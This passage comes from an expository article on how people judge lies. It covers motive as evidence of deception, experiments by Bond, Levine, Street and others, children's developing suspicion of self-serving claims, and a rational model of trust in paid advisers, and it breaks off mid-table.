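The belief should reduce the appeal of lying without removing it. Suppose a convincing truth pays $10 and a convincing lie $20, and a student expects viewers to believe 67% of truths and 51% of lies, like the average student in the earlier experiment. She would expect to earn an average of $6.70 by telling the truth and $10.20 by lying. The students who told the truth must have expected an even bigger gap between how often truths and lies are believed, or had some other reason, such as not wanting to mislead a viewer. Making up a news story may hardly feel like lying when nobody has to believe it.

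Honest speakers could be harmed by being too confident that others will believe the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest that people who expect others to believe them may do too little to make their statements credible. For instance, an innocent suspect might not look for the receipt that shows where she was.

### When innocent and guilty people share a motive

Suppose the police question 100 suspects, of whom 30 are guilty. Three of the guilty suspects confess and the other 27 deny the crime, as do all 70 innocent suspects. All 97 who deny it have an obvious motive to lie, since they want to go free, but only 27 of them (28%) are lying. An officer who disbelieved every denial would be wrong about the 70 innocent suspects.

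Now suppose the police press harder, and 2 of the innocent suspects confess to make the questioning stop, while the guilty suspects behave as before.

| | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, before the pressure | 70 | 27 | 28% |
| Confessions, before the pressure | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Denials, after the pressure | 68 | 27 | 28% |
| Confessions, after the pressure | 3 | 2 | 40% |

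A confession is now more likely to be false than a denial, even though only the people who deny have an obvious motive to lie. Two people falsely confessing out of fear are enough to cause this, because so few others confessed.

A standard rule of probability shows how much an officer learns from seeing the motive:

odds of a lie, given the motive = odds of a lie beforehand × (share of lies with the motive ÷ share of truths with the motive)

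Before the pressure, the suspects told 27 lies and made 73 true statements. The motive was visible in all 27 lies and in 70 of the true statements (96%). It was therefore only about 1.04 times as common among lies, and noticing it raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 27% to 28%. After the pressure, the motive was visible in 27 of 29 lies (93%) and 68 of 71 true statements (96%). Because it was now slightly less common among lies, an obvious motive to lie is very weak evidence of honesty in these later statements.

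An officer could still be right to doubt most denials if most of her suspects were guilty. If 90 of the 100 were guilty, and 81 of them denied it along with all 10 innocent suspects, then 81 of the 91 denials would be lies. But her reason for doubt would be whatever evidence had led the police to so many guilty people. The suspects' wish to go free would be no more informative than before, since the innocent ones would share it.

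Jurors who discount a defendant's testimony because she wants an acquittal will discount it just as heavily if she is innocent. An innocent defendant can't get rid of that motive, and the only answer to the charge she could give without an obvious motive to lie is a false confession.

A motive to lie helps identify liars only when it is more common among liars than among truth-tellers. It was more common among liars in the die-roll game, because they reported numbers that paid, while some honest players had to report a six, which paid nothing. In Bond and colleagues' experiment, motive distinguished liars from truth-tellers perfectly, because every speaker did what the incentive favoured. Motive is nearly useless for telling a guilty person's denial from an innocent person's, because both want to go free.

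## When judges see both the incentive and the behaviour

A listener can usually consider both a speaker's behaviour and his interests, and the two may conflict. A salesman on commission, for example, may look sincere. Bond and colleagues tested how judges respond when they have both kinds of evidence. In their experiment, the incentive predicted lying so well that a judge who relied on it alone would never have been wrong.

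### The clock and the school course

Thirty-two students acted as speakers. Each named a favourite and a least favourite course from high school, then watched a clock for 15 minutes, a task that students in a pilot test had found boring. Another student then told the speaker, on camera, to describe one of the two courses. The speaker could claim to like or dislike it, but one answer would be better for the experiment. Speakers who gave that answer could leave straight afterwards with full credit, while those who gave the other would have to watch the clock for 15 more minutes.

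For half of the 32 speakers, the convenient answer was a lie, such as claiming to dislike a favourite course, and for the other half it was the truth. Favourite and least favourite courses were equally common in both groups, so the lies and the truths contained the same mix of praise and complaint. All the speakers gave the convenient answer, which produced 16 lies and 16 truths.

Bond and colleagues then showed the recordings to 244 other students, who marked each one "lie" or "truth". Some judges saw the instructions and then the description by the speaker who had received them. Others saw instructions and descriptions as separate items, shuffled and taken from different pairs of students. For each set of instructions, these judges had to say whether the person who received them had gone on to lie.

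| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Incentive, then the speaker with sound | 99.1% |
| Incentive only | 97.3% |
| Speaker only, with sound | 58.4% |
| Speaker only, silent | 50.6% |
| Incentive, then the speaker, silent | 76.5% |

People clearly connect motive with lying. Judges who went by the incentive alone were nearly always right, presumably because they assumed that people would do whatever got them out of watching the clock. By comparison, the most accurate group in Bond and DePaulo's review, which judged from behaviour, was right 73% of the time.

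Judges who saw only the silent video were no more accurate than chance. Yet judges who watched it after seeing the incentive were about 21 percentage points less accurate than judges who saw only the incentive. Judges who saw both called 29% of the truth-tellers liars and believed 18% of the liars.

The incentive still strongly influenced judges who saw the silent video. Without the video, judges in the same experiment said "lie" for 98% of the incentives to lie and 3% of the incentives to be honest, a difference of 95 points. With it, the figures were 82% and 29%, a difference of 53 points, so the incentive lost nearly half of its effect. Scores with the video also varied more than chance would produce if all the judges had been equally good, so some probably followed the incentive while others gave it little weight.

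People use motive almost perfectly when they have nothing else to go on, but many rely on it less once they can watch the speaker. It is therefore too simple to say that they rely on motive more than on demeanour. Truth-default theory can accommodate this, because a dishonest-seeming demeanour is one of Levine's triggers. But the theory gives no rule for which cue should prevail when the motive suggests honesty and the demeanour suggests deception.

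### Why a silent video changed their minds

The judges erred more often by disbelieving truth-tellers than by believing liars, and the judges who saw only the incentive plainly expected almost everyone to give in to it. Both findings count against the explanation that the judges thought the speakers were too principled to lie just to escape a boring task, since judges who thought that should mainly have erred by believing liars.

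The judges might also have relied on whatever they saw last, which was always the speaker. Bond and colleagues reject this because the judges saw deception in the behaviour more often when it followed an incentive to be honest. If the judges had used only the latest information, the incentive should have made no difference. This is evidence against a pure recency effect, but the judges could still have given more weight to what they saw last without ignoring the incentive. Showing the video before the incentive would have tested that.

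Bond and colleagues suggest that truth-tellers may attract extra suspicion because they expect the truth to come out and so make less effort than liars to look honest. Their data count against this explanation, because judges who saw only the silent video scored 50.6%, and they would have scored below 50% if the liars had looked more honest than the truth-tellers.

Another possible explanation is the dilution effect, in which useless information makes people rely less on useful information. For example, someone might predict a student's grades less confidently from her study habits after also hearing what she eats for breakfast. Bond and colleagues doubt that this happened, partly because people who show the effect still recognise the extra information as irrelevant, whereas most people consider behaviour essential to judging honesty. Also, judges who could hear the speaker as well as see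 them showed no dilution, scoring 99.1%.

The explanation that Bond and colleagues take most seriously as a limit on their argument is familiarity with the situation. James Stiff and colleagues proposed in 1989 that people depend on nonverbal behaviour mainly in unfamiliar situations, and that in familiar ones they consider whether what the speaker says is plausible. The incentive made the situation familiar to the judges, who could attend to the words when the sound was on but had only the speaker's appearance when it was off.

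The sound probably also helped in a simpler way, by letting judges compare the speaker's words with the instructions. The instructions specified whether the speaker was to describe a favourite or a least favourite course, so a judge who had heard "your favourite" and then heard the speaker complain about the course could tell that this was a lie, whatever the incentive. The 99.1% score therefore does not show that judges preferred motive to demeanour, because they could identify the lies from the words alone. In the silent version, they had to guess from the speaker's face whether the speaker had followed the instructions. They may also have assumed that the experimenters had a reason for showing them the video.

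Bond and colleagues conclude that nonverbal signs of lying fascinate people but signs of honesty do not, which would explain why the silent video led to more false accusations than misplaced belief. In a 2009 study, Masip and colleagues taught people bogus signs of either lying or truthfulness. Both kinds of training changed people's judgments, but training in signs of lying changed them more.

Real incentives rarely predict lying as well as this one did, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. Speakers could please the experimenter and escape boredom by telling a lie that harmed nobody. In Levine, Kim and Hamel's experiments, a little over 60% of people deceived when the truth was a problem for them, and hardly anyone deceived when it wasn't. If half of the speakers had such a problem, a judge who knew which ones and relied only on that would be right about 80% of the time. She could do somewhat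 better by also considering other evidence, though silent video of the kind Bond and colleagues used would still not help.

### Background facts

Knowing about a situation can help a judge in ways that have little to do with motive. In 2010 Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw published ten studies under the title *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*. They gave some judges background information before asking them to tell lies from truths. Bond and colleagues describe this information as either what is normal or possible in a situation, or facts about the case, such as a preliminary report on a crime that a suspect denied committing.

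For example, a suspect might calmly say that he was buying milk in a shop at nine in the evening. A judge who knows nothing else has only his manner to go on, but one who has read that the shop closed at eight can see that something is wrong with his story.

The informed judges did significantly better than judges who lacked the information. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) quotes Levine as saying that useful context can raise accuracy from the usual 54% or so to as much as 75%. Levine also cites a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when they judged interviews about issues on their own campus.

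In nine of the ten studies, the researchers varied only the background information. The speakers' behaviour was the same for both groups of judges, so it can't explain the improvement. The studies therefore give no reason to think that reading behaviour contributed to the gain. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), published by a firm that teaches interrogation, nonetheless presents them as support for the firm's own method, which includes reading clusters of nonverbal behaviour alongside the evidence.

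The judges did not always use the information they had. In the first study, telling them what people normally do did not improve their accuracy. In a later study, accuracy rose only after Blair, Levine and Shaw motivated the judges, pointed out the relevant information and explained what it meant. Together with the results for the silent video, this suggests that a useful fact may have little effect on judges when they can watch the speaker and nobody tells them that the fact matters more.

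These studies are only indirect evidence about motive, because the background mostly let judges compare a statement with what they knew, which is a separate trigger in Levine's theory. A case report may also show who stood to gain from a crime, so attention to motive could explain some of the improvement, but probably not much.

### People who look honest

Demeanour reliably misleads judges because people differ greatly in how honest they look, and the difference has little to do with whether they are lying. Levine and seven colleagues studied this in *Sender Demeanor* (2011). Levine attributes an honest appearance to 11 behaviours and impressions that observers take in together. How honest someone looks seems fairly stable from one audience to the next, and Levine reports that it also generalises across cultures.

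Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, calls speakers "matched" when their demeanour fits their honesty and "mismatched" when it does not. Nearly everyone judges matched speakers correctly and mismatched speakers wrongly. Levine himself would make a poor witness by this standard because he has no visual memory, as he explains in his essay on content and context, and so cannot honestly give a visually detailed description of something he saw.

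Suppose judges believe one person 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, whether or not the person is lying. The judges will be right about 80% of the first person's truths and 20% of his lies. For the second person, the figures are 40% and 60%. Average accuracy is 50% for both, although the judges agree with one another and are responding to a real difference in how the two people come across.

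*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* is a later analysis of more than 45,000 judgments. It used several messages from each speaker, so the effect of the speaker could be separated from that of the particular message. It found no evidence that some speakers are easier to read than others overall, which counts against the idea that certain people are transparent whatever they say. But the same speaker's lies and truths could differ in how easy they were to detect, as one would expect if a person seems about equally honest whether lying or telling the truth. Judges differed in how readily they said "lie", but hardly at all in accuracy.

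If accuracy depends so little on who is judging, looking for people with a talent for reading faces may not help much. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour, investigate before the interview, and check what the person says against what they have found out.

### Belief as an educated guess

The psychologist Chris Street agrees with Levine that most behavioural cues are weak, but disagrees about why people believe so much of what they hear. Street (2015) proposes in *ALIED* that people are adaptive lie detectors. When they have good evidence about a particular statement, such as a confession that it was false, they use it. Otherwise, they rely on what they know about statements of that kind. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, the sensible guess is usually that a statement is true. On this account, truth bias is a way of coping with uncertainty, and the same reasoning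 should produce a bias towards disbelief where most people lie.

Street, Bischof and colleagues tested this in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (2015) by varying both the context and the quality of the cues. They told 80 participants about a trivia game in which players could cheat and every player later denied cheating. The game never took place, so the researchers could decide how informative each cue would be.

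Participants first learned about four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice or pauses in the middle of sentences. On each trial they read that a player had shown one of these cues, guessed whether the player's denial was a lie, and found out whether they were right. After 40 trials with a cue, they had a good idea of how informative it was. Depending on the cue, players who showed it were honest between 20% and 80% of the time. Cues were informative near either end of this range and useless at 50%.

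The researchers then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the others that it was difficult and that most players had cheated. Everyone judged 80 more denials, this time without learning the answers.

When the cue was useless, participants who thought the game was easy believed 67% of the denials, while those who thought it was difficult believed 41%, a bias towards disbelief. As Street had predicted, the context made less difference when the cues were more informative.

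One way to describe this behaviour is with a formula that combines the two kinds of information:

share of denials believed = (cue × context) ÷ [(cue × context) + (1 − cue) × (1 − context)]

Here "cue" is the share of players showing the cue who were honest during training, and "context" is the share of players whom the participant expects to be honest. The researchers estimated that participants behaved as if the context figure was about 60% for the easy game and 40% for the difficult one. The formula then gives these predictions:

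| Honest players among those showing the cue | Believed, easy game | Believed, difficult game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 14% | 13 points |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 80% | 86% | 73% | 13 points |

Street and colleagues cautiously prefer the rule that combines both kinds of information, but a simpler rule, in which people use only the stronger kind, fitted the data nearly as well. Participants seemed to differ in which rule they followed.

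The experiment concerned the base rate of lying, not motive. Every player denied cheating and had the same reason to do so, and participants learned only whether lying was common or rare. They read descriptions such as "higher pitched voice" on a screen, which is very different from seeing and hearing a nervous person answer questions.

That difference may explain why Street's participants look sensible and Bond's judges do not. Street and colleagues had used 160 trials of feedback to teach their participants which cues were useless. Bond and colleagues gave their judges no such training, and people who think they can read a face have no reason to use other evidence. Street's account predicts poor accuracy when people misjudge how informative a cue is. People may therefore often follow the reasonable procedure he describes, but with a wrong estimate of how informative demeanour is.

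Other evidence suggests that people neglect general information when judging lies. Bond and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Schul and others, who told judges that at most a third of the events they would see were deceptive. The judges could have scored at least 67% by answering "truth" every time, but they scored less than 60%. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* compared people's suspicions with those of an accurate statistical lie detector. People gave too little weight to how surprising an outcome was and too much to whether they had lost or had been lying themselves. In one experiment, they caught only 36% of the lies.

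### What the two theories predict

Levine and Street agree that strong evidence about a statement should decide the matter. They differ mainly about what happens without it.

| | Truth-default theory | Adaptive lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Why people usually believe | They passively presume honesty | They guess from experience that most statements are true |
| Weak cues, in a setting where most people lie | Belief until something triggers doubt | A bias towards disbelief |
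| Mental effort | Doubt takes extra effort | Disbelief is as easy as belief when the context suggests lying |
| Lies become more common, and listeners expect them | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |

The last row is Street's reading of both theories, and it would be a good test of them. Under Park and Levine's formula, accuracy falls as lies become more common if people remain truth-biased. Street argues that accuracy should instead rise among listeners who expect lies, because guessing that a speaker is lying would be right more often.

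Street cites a 1997 study by Millar and Millar in which suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies when they were mentally busy as when they were not. If doubt took extra effort, the busy group should have doubted less. Street also reports that truth bias shrinks when judges may answer "unsure", which suggests that some judges who seem to believe a speaker are only guessing because they have to choose.

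Levine's 2021 article, which Street edited, effectively replies to Street's account without mentioning it. Street's participants had to judge honesty, so on Levine's view they had already left the default state. His example of people still in that state is participants in studies where research assistants pose as fellow participants. They almost never suspect the assistants, so their accuracy at detecting this deception is close to zero. It is hard to describe them as making an educated guess, since they do not seem to consider whether to believe the assistants.

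The reply is good, but it means that most of the available evidence can't count against truth-default theory, because nearly every lie-detection experiment asks for a judgment. It also doesn't explain why a prompted judge should lean towards disbelief. Participants whom Levine warned about deception stayed truth-biased, whereas Street's second group believed only 41% of denials when the cue was useless. The instructions probably account for the difference, since hearing that someone might lie is a much weaker reason for doubt than hearing that most of the players did.

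A dispute about whether distrust makes people worse at detecting lies prompted Levine's article. In 2020, Mariëlle Stel and colleagues found that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as *more* deceitful than liars, which they attributed partly to false beliefs about cues. Levine objects that useless cues can lower accuracy towards chance but not far below it. The result for Bond's silent video fits Levine's argument, since accuracy fell to about halfway between the score for the incentive alone and chance. Stel and van Dijk's *Response* (2021) defends the original finding and mentions Street's educated guess as a possible explanation of truth bias.

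Street mainly objects to truth-default theory because its list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that makes a listener disbelieve counts as a trigger, no observation of disbelief could contradict the theory. His own account has a similar weakness, because "context" covers past experience, general beliefs about people and what one knows about the speaker, and Street admits that he can't explain how people select or combine these. A researcher who finds an unexpected bias can probably find some context to explain it.

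This vagueness matters especially for motive. Street replies to Bond and colleagues that an incentive and a speaker's behaviour are both evidence about the particular statement, and that his account does not cover how people combine two such pieces of evidence. He suggests that behaviour may outweigh the incentive because it is more noticeable. He also argues that using the behaviour was not misguided, since judges still scored just under 80%. This argument is weak, because judges scored only 50.6% from the silent video alone and would have done much better without it.

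By contrast, Street treats the belief that salespeople often lie as context. The commission on a used car could be classed either way, because it applies to this claim about this car but also to every other claim the salesman makes. If it counts as context, buyers should disregard it when they have good evidence about the car itself. The readers in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* behaved rather like this. When they learned of a motive, they doubted the weaker harassment statements but still believed the strong one. Bond's judges had no good evidence besides the incentive, yet they disregarded it and relied on a silent video.

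## Claims that serve or hurt the speaker, judged by children and adults

Most of Bond's judges assumed that a speaker would say whatever got him out of watching the clock. Children seem to take some years to make the same assumption about a stranger in a story. Mills and Keil (2005) studied this in *The Development of Cynicism*, using characters whose claims either served or hurt their own interests.

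### A close race

In *You would say that*, Jarrett (2005) reports that Mills and Keil tested 60 children in groups with average ages of 6, 8 and 10. In one story, a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize, and it is unclear whether he won. He then claims either that he won, which would earn him the prize, or that he lost. Each child heard twelve short stories of this kind and rated how much they believed the character, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

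Like adults, the 8- and 10-year-olds believed characters such as Michael more when they said they had lost. The 6-year-olds believed them more when they said they had won. Children's judgments therefore reverse between 6 and 8, which is more than a growing suspicion of people who claim prizes.

Mixing Memory's *Cynical from a Young Age* (2006) describes control stories in which the children knew the outcome. Some characters truthfully said they had won, and others falsely said they had lost. Children of every age believed the truthful winners much more than the false losers. The older children evidently discounted the self-serving claim "I won" only when the facts left room for doubt.

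Jarrett's explanation for the 6-year-olds' answers is that they naively assume that someone who wants to win will win. If so, Michael's wish for the prize affected their guess about the race more than their opinion of his honesty. A child who thinks he probably won has good reason to believe him when he says so, and isn't necessarily gullible. The rating scale can't separate that guess from an opinion of his honesty.

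In a second experiment, Mills and Keil added a group of 12-year-olds. They told children that a character's claim was wrong and asked them to choose whether he had lied, made a mistake, or been biased by his wishes without realising it. All age groups mostly explained false claims against the speaker's interest as mistakes. The three younger groups mostly explained self-serving false claims as lies, while the 12-year-olds chose bias about as often as lying.

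The 6-year-olds already knew that people lie to get things, but they used this knowledge only to explain a claim they knew was false, not to doubt one that might be. Explaining is easier because the experimenter has already raised the possibility of error. In Levine's terms, the younger children seem to have understood that people lie for a reason before a visible reason could act as a trigger for suspicion.

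Children may seem to start explaining claims by bias late partly because of the answers they can choose from. In *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, Elashi and Mills (2015) found that children as young as 7 rated other people as more likely than themselves to behave in biased ways, so children apparently have some idea of bias well before 12. But in a story about a boy and a prize, "he lied" is a simpler answer, and a younger child may choose it without rejecting bias as an explanation.

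### Games against someone who wants you to lose

Three-year-olds can miss a motive to deceive even when an adult explains it. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a 1999 game by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. Before they chose, a woman always pointed to the empty bowl. The experimenters called her "tricky" and explained that she would keep the sticker if the child guessed wrong. The youngest children saw where the sticker was after each of ten rounds, yet they did not learn to pick the bowl she had not pointed to.

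Mascaro and Morin conclude that 3-year-olds are simply very trusting. They argue that children of this age can resist a confident adult and can grasp that a statement might be false. Three-year-olds reject a confident claim that contradicts what they can see. When Mascaro told 3-year-olds outright that an informant's statement was "not true", they worked out where the hidden object was, although many later remembered the informant as having pointed to the right place. Children this young are also poor deceivers, and when they play hide-and-seek they often announce where they are going to hide.

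Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, reported three studies of children aged 3 to 5. Even the youngest preferred information from a kind speaker to information from an unkind one. Children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until about age 4. The ability to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive also emerged at around 4 and improved over the next two years.

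In those studies the experimenters described the speaker's character or intentions, but in other games children learn only the rules about who wins what. In *Playing by the Rules*, Reyes-Jaquez and Echols (2015) asked 128 participants (adults and children aged 5, 7 or 9) to guess where a prize was, with help from a partner who had seen it hidden. The partner earned prizes either when the guess was right or when it was wrong. Participants trusted the partner more when both players gained from a right guess, even without learning whether earlier advice had been true.

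A 5-year-old distrusts this partner while a 6-year-old believes Michael, perhaps because the partner gains only if the child loses, whereas Michael's prize takes nothing from the listener. Nothing in the game suggests that the partner's wishes affect where the prize is, so the child also cannot use what the partner wants to judge what is probably true.

People who distrust a speaker for this reason can be quite wrong. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, tested 64 children aged 4 to 8 from a village in northern Namibia, in pairs who knew each other well. One child saw which of two balls held sweets and marked a ball with a stick, and the other then chose a ball. In half of the pairs, the children won or lost together, while in the other half a wrong choice gave the sweets to the child who had placed the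 stick.

Children mistrusted hints more often when their interests conflicted with those of the child giving the hint. But the children giving hints rarely deceived anyone, and conflicting interests did not significantly change how often they did. So the listeners were right that the other children had a motive to deceive, but mostly wrong to infer that they were deceiving. Stengelin and colleagues suggest that the children giving hints may have cared about their reputation with friends, or expected everybody to share the sweets afterwards, as Hai||om custom encourages. A few may have told the truth expecting not to be believed, as senders can in Gneezy's game. Listeners rejected almost a third of the hints even when both sides won or lost together, so incentives were not the only reason for their mistrust.

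### A nice speaker or a knowledgeable one

Someone with no wish to deceive can still be wrong, so a child also has to consider what the speaker knows. In *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015) asked 187 children aged 3 to 5 to choose between two names for the same unfamiliar object, one given by a competent but mean informant and the other by a nice but incompetent one. The children chose the two names equally often when they learned about competence from each informant's past behaviour, but favoured the competent, mean informant when the experimenters used a trait label instead.

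In an earlier study by the same researchers, *When do children trust the expert?* (2013), children gave more weight to niceness. They heard from two experts, only one of whom knew about the subject in question, and often chose the wrong expert when that one was nice and the right one was mean. The children had to work out whose expertise applied, and 3-year-olds did this less well than 5-year-olds even when niceness wasn't a factor. Together, the two studies suggest that young children rely on niceness when competence is hard to judge. The Psychologist reports that Landrum and her colleagues worried this would leave children vulnerable to anyone who pretended to be friendly.

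We can't learn much about motive from either study, though. A mean person gains nothing by giving the wrong name for a toy, so a child who ignores the meanness may be reasoning well. Children do seem to notice the difference between meanness and a motive to deceive. According to the Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant*, 4- to 7-year-olds were less likely to trust informants described as lying or as having antisocial intentions than those described only as mean.

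### Whether doubt about motives is learned

The table lists the main findings in order of age. The ages are approximate, and the tasks differ so much that small differences between rows mean little.

| Age | What children do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Contradict statements they believe to be false |
| 3 | Prefer a kind informant, but keep following a single deceptive one |
| 4 to 5 | Begin to distrust a known liar, and a partner who gains if they lose |
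| 8 | Discount a stranger's self-serving claim about an uncertain outcome |
| 12 | Explain false self-serving claims by bias as well as by lying |

On the whole, this supports the view that belief comes first and doubt about motives comes later. But children are never simply credulous. Sperber and colleagues point out that infants of 16 months already notice when somebody uses a familiar word wrongly. Children can check a statement against what they see long before they take the speaker's interests into account.

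It is less clear whether children learn to doubt motives or grow into it. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, propose that children adjust their trust to the people around them. A small child deals mostly with caregivers, who rarely gain by harming her, and later spends more time with other children, who sometimes do. On this account, a 3-year-old's trust is a fairly good estimate of how often the people around her lie to her. That sounds as much like Street's educated guess as like Levine's passive default.

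The Namibian results may fit this idea. Mistrust did not increase between ages 4 and 8 in that village, possibly because children there spend their days in mixed-age groups of peers from early on and had already learned it by 4. However, with 64 children, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of age. A direct test would compare children of the same age who have spent different amounts of time among peers.

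Even a firm answer about when children start to consider a speaker's interests would not settle the argument between Levine and Sperber about adults. Children might not start until age eight and still grow into adults who consider those interests from the start of every conversation.

### A criminal who wants stricter courts

Experiments on adults have mostly measured persuasion, meaning whether a speech changes the audience's opinion. The classic one is *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams. Some people read an argument by Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a fictional career criminal, that the courts should be more lenient, and others read his argument that they should be stricter. Other groups read the same arguments from a respected public official.

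Aronson reports in his textbook *The Social Animal* that Napolitano persuaded nobody when he argued for leniency, and that opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was as persuasive as the official.

The audience probably saw no selfish reason for him to say it. They may also have thought that a criminal knows better than most people what deters crime, and found his expertise more convincing once self-interest no longer explained his opinion. The result shows that an apparent interest can destroy a speaker's influence. It doesn't show that people thought he was lying when he argued for leniency, because they might have thought he was sincere but biased.

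In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two kinds of bias. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has an inaccurate view of the facts because of his background or sympathies. A speaker with a *reporting bias* may know the facts but is unwilling to state them, for example because his audience would dislike them. Mills and Keil's 12-year-olds drew a similar distinction between bias and lying.

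In one study, students at the University of Massachusetts received a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. To suggest a knowledge bias, the researchers described the candidate as having ties either to business or to the environmental movement. To suggest a reporting bias, they described his audience as either the company's supporters or environmentalists. The speech seemed less biased and persuaded more people when it went against what they would expect from his background or audience.

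Every group received the same speech, but surprise could explain part of the difference. Richard Petty and colleagues reported in 2001 that people examine arguments more closely when a speaker unexpectedly goes against his own interest. Closer attention would help a speaker with good arguments and hurt one with bad ones, whatever the audience thought of his honesty.

Later work supports the idea that people distinguish bias from dishonesty. In experiments published in 2020, Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Petty found that people can consider a source honest and still find it less credible because it is biased. They also found that people are more surprised when a biased source changes sides than when an untrustworthy one does. This makes sense because people expect a biased source to keep taking the same side, but don't expect a liar to be consistent.

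A listener who discounts a self-serving claim may suspect that the speaker is lying, or may think that he has fooled himself. The projected motive model concerns only suspected lies, but in an experiment that measures only how far people believe or agree with the claim, both reactions will look like effects of motive.

### Why a claim against interest is strong evidence

An admission of defeat, like a reported six in the die-roll game, is believable because people rarely gain by faking it. Suppose 100 boys run close races and 50 win. Twenty of the losers say they won. Two of the winners say they lost, perhaps because they misread the finish.

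| Claim | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won" | 48 | 20 | 71% |
| "I lost" | 30 | 2 | 94% |

A loser is 15 times as likely as a winner to say "I lost" (60% against 4%), while a winner is only 2.4 times as likely as a loser to say "I won" (96% against 40%). The 8-year-olds were therefore right to believe the boy who said he had lost, as long as boys in his position sometimes lie to win a prize and hardly ever lie to avoid one.

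That proviso can fail when the speaker has an interest that the listener can't see. Michael might be letting a friend have the prize, just as an innocent suspect may confess to end an interrogation. A speaker with no motive to lie can also be honestly mistaken. Napolitano had nothing to gain from stricter courts, but he could still have been wrong about whether they reduce crime.

### Small concessions

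A speaker can take advantage of people's tendency to believe claims that hurt the person making them. A man selling a car might volunteer that the radio cuts out, and then say that the engine is perfect. His admission is excellent evidence about the radio, but the buyer may also take it as evidence that he is honest, and so believe him about the engine, which matters far more.

Whether a buyer should trust a seller more about a car's engine because he admits a small defect, such as a faulty radio, depends on which sellers make such admissions. Suppose that 70 of 100 sellers are honest about the engine and 30 are hiding a fault. If 60% of the honest sellers and 20% of the dishonest ones mention a small defect, then 42 of the 48 sellers who mention one are honest, or 88%. But once the dishonest sellers notice that these admissions win trust and make them just as often, 42 of 60 are honest,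 or 70%, which is the same as the share among all sellers.

Admitting a weakness does not always make a speaker more persuasive, because the audience also learns about the weakness. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe pooled studies comparing one-sided messages with messages that mentioned opposing points. Messages that raised an objection and then answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones. Advertisements that admitted a weakness and left it unanswered also gained credibility, but they were no more persuasive overall.

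A large concession is harder to use as cover for a lie. A seller hiding a £1,000 engine fault could profitably admit to a £50 radio fault to win the buyer's trust, but he would gain nothing by admitting to a £1,200 gearbox problem, because the admission would cost him more than the lie could earn.

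## Advice from people who are paid to give it

A man selling his own car wants the buyer to think well of it whatever its condition, but an adviser's interests are often more mixed. A neighbour who recommends a credit card to a woman may earn a bonus if she signs up, but he may also like her and want her to have a good card. The projected motive model predicts that the bonus will make her more doubtful. It isn't a guide to how much doubt would be reasonable, or how far the neighbour's goodwill should offset it.

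In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) propose a mathematical model of motivational vigilance, which means adjusting belief in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Their model extends a framework called Rational Speech Acts, in which a listener interprets a remark by asking why the speaker chose it over the other things he could have said. If a friend says that some of the plums are ripe, for example, she concludes that others are not, because otherwise he would have said "all". Earlier models of this kind assumed that the speaker was either entirely cooperative or entirely hostile, but this one also allows for anything in between.

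### From the adviser's interests to the listener's belief

The model starts with what the adviser wants, which is a mixture of the listener's reward and his own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward

Lambda (λ) stands for his benevolence. At λ = 0 he cares only about himself, at λ = 1 only about her, and at λ = 0.5 about both equally.

The adviser then considers what a trusting listener would do after hearing each possible statement, and he tends to pick the statement that leads to the highest joint reward. A number called β (beta) sets how reliably he does so. At β = 0 he picks at random, and at a very high β he always picks the statement with the highest joint reward.

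The listener then judges the card by asking how likely this adviser would have been to recommend it if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. The bigger the difference, the more she learns from his advice.

A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose she is choosing between a new card and an ordinary one. The new card is equally likely to be good for her (a gain of 1) or bad (a loss of 1), and the ordinary card is worth 0 to both of them. The adviser knows whether the new card is good, expects her to do as he says, and has a β of 4. He may also earn a bonus worth 1 to him if she takes the new card. The published model is richer, since it includes a wider range of statements and a trusting listener who doesn't always follow the advice. In the simple version:

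chance that he recommends the new card = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4 × joint reward))

For an adviser with λ = 0.5 and no bonus, the joint reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if the card is good, and the formula gives an 88% chance that he recommends it. If the card is bad, the joint reward is −0.5 and the chance is 12%. Good and bad cards were initially equally likely, so her belief that the card is good should rise from 50% to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%.

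With the bonus, a good card gives a joint reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and he recommends it 98% of the time. A bad card gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so her loss and his gain cancel out and he recommends it half the time. Her belief that a recommended card is good should be 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.50), or 66%. The table shows the same calculation for a more selfish adviser and a kinder one.

| Benevolence (λ) | Bonus | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Her belief that the card is good |
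|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 69% | 31% | 69% |
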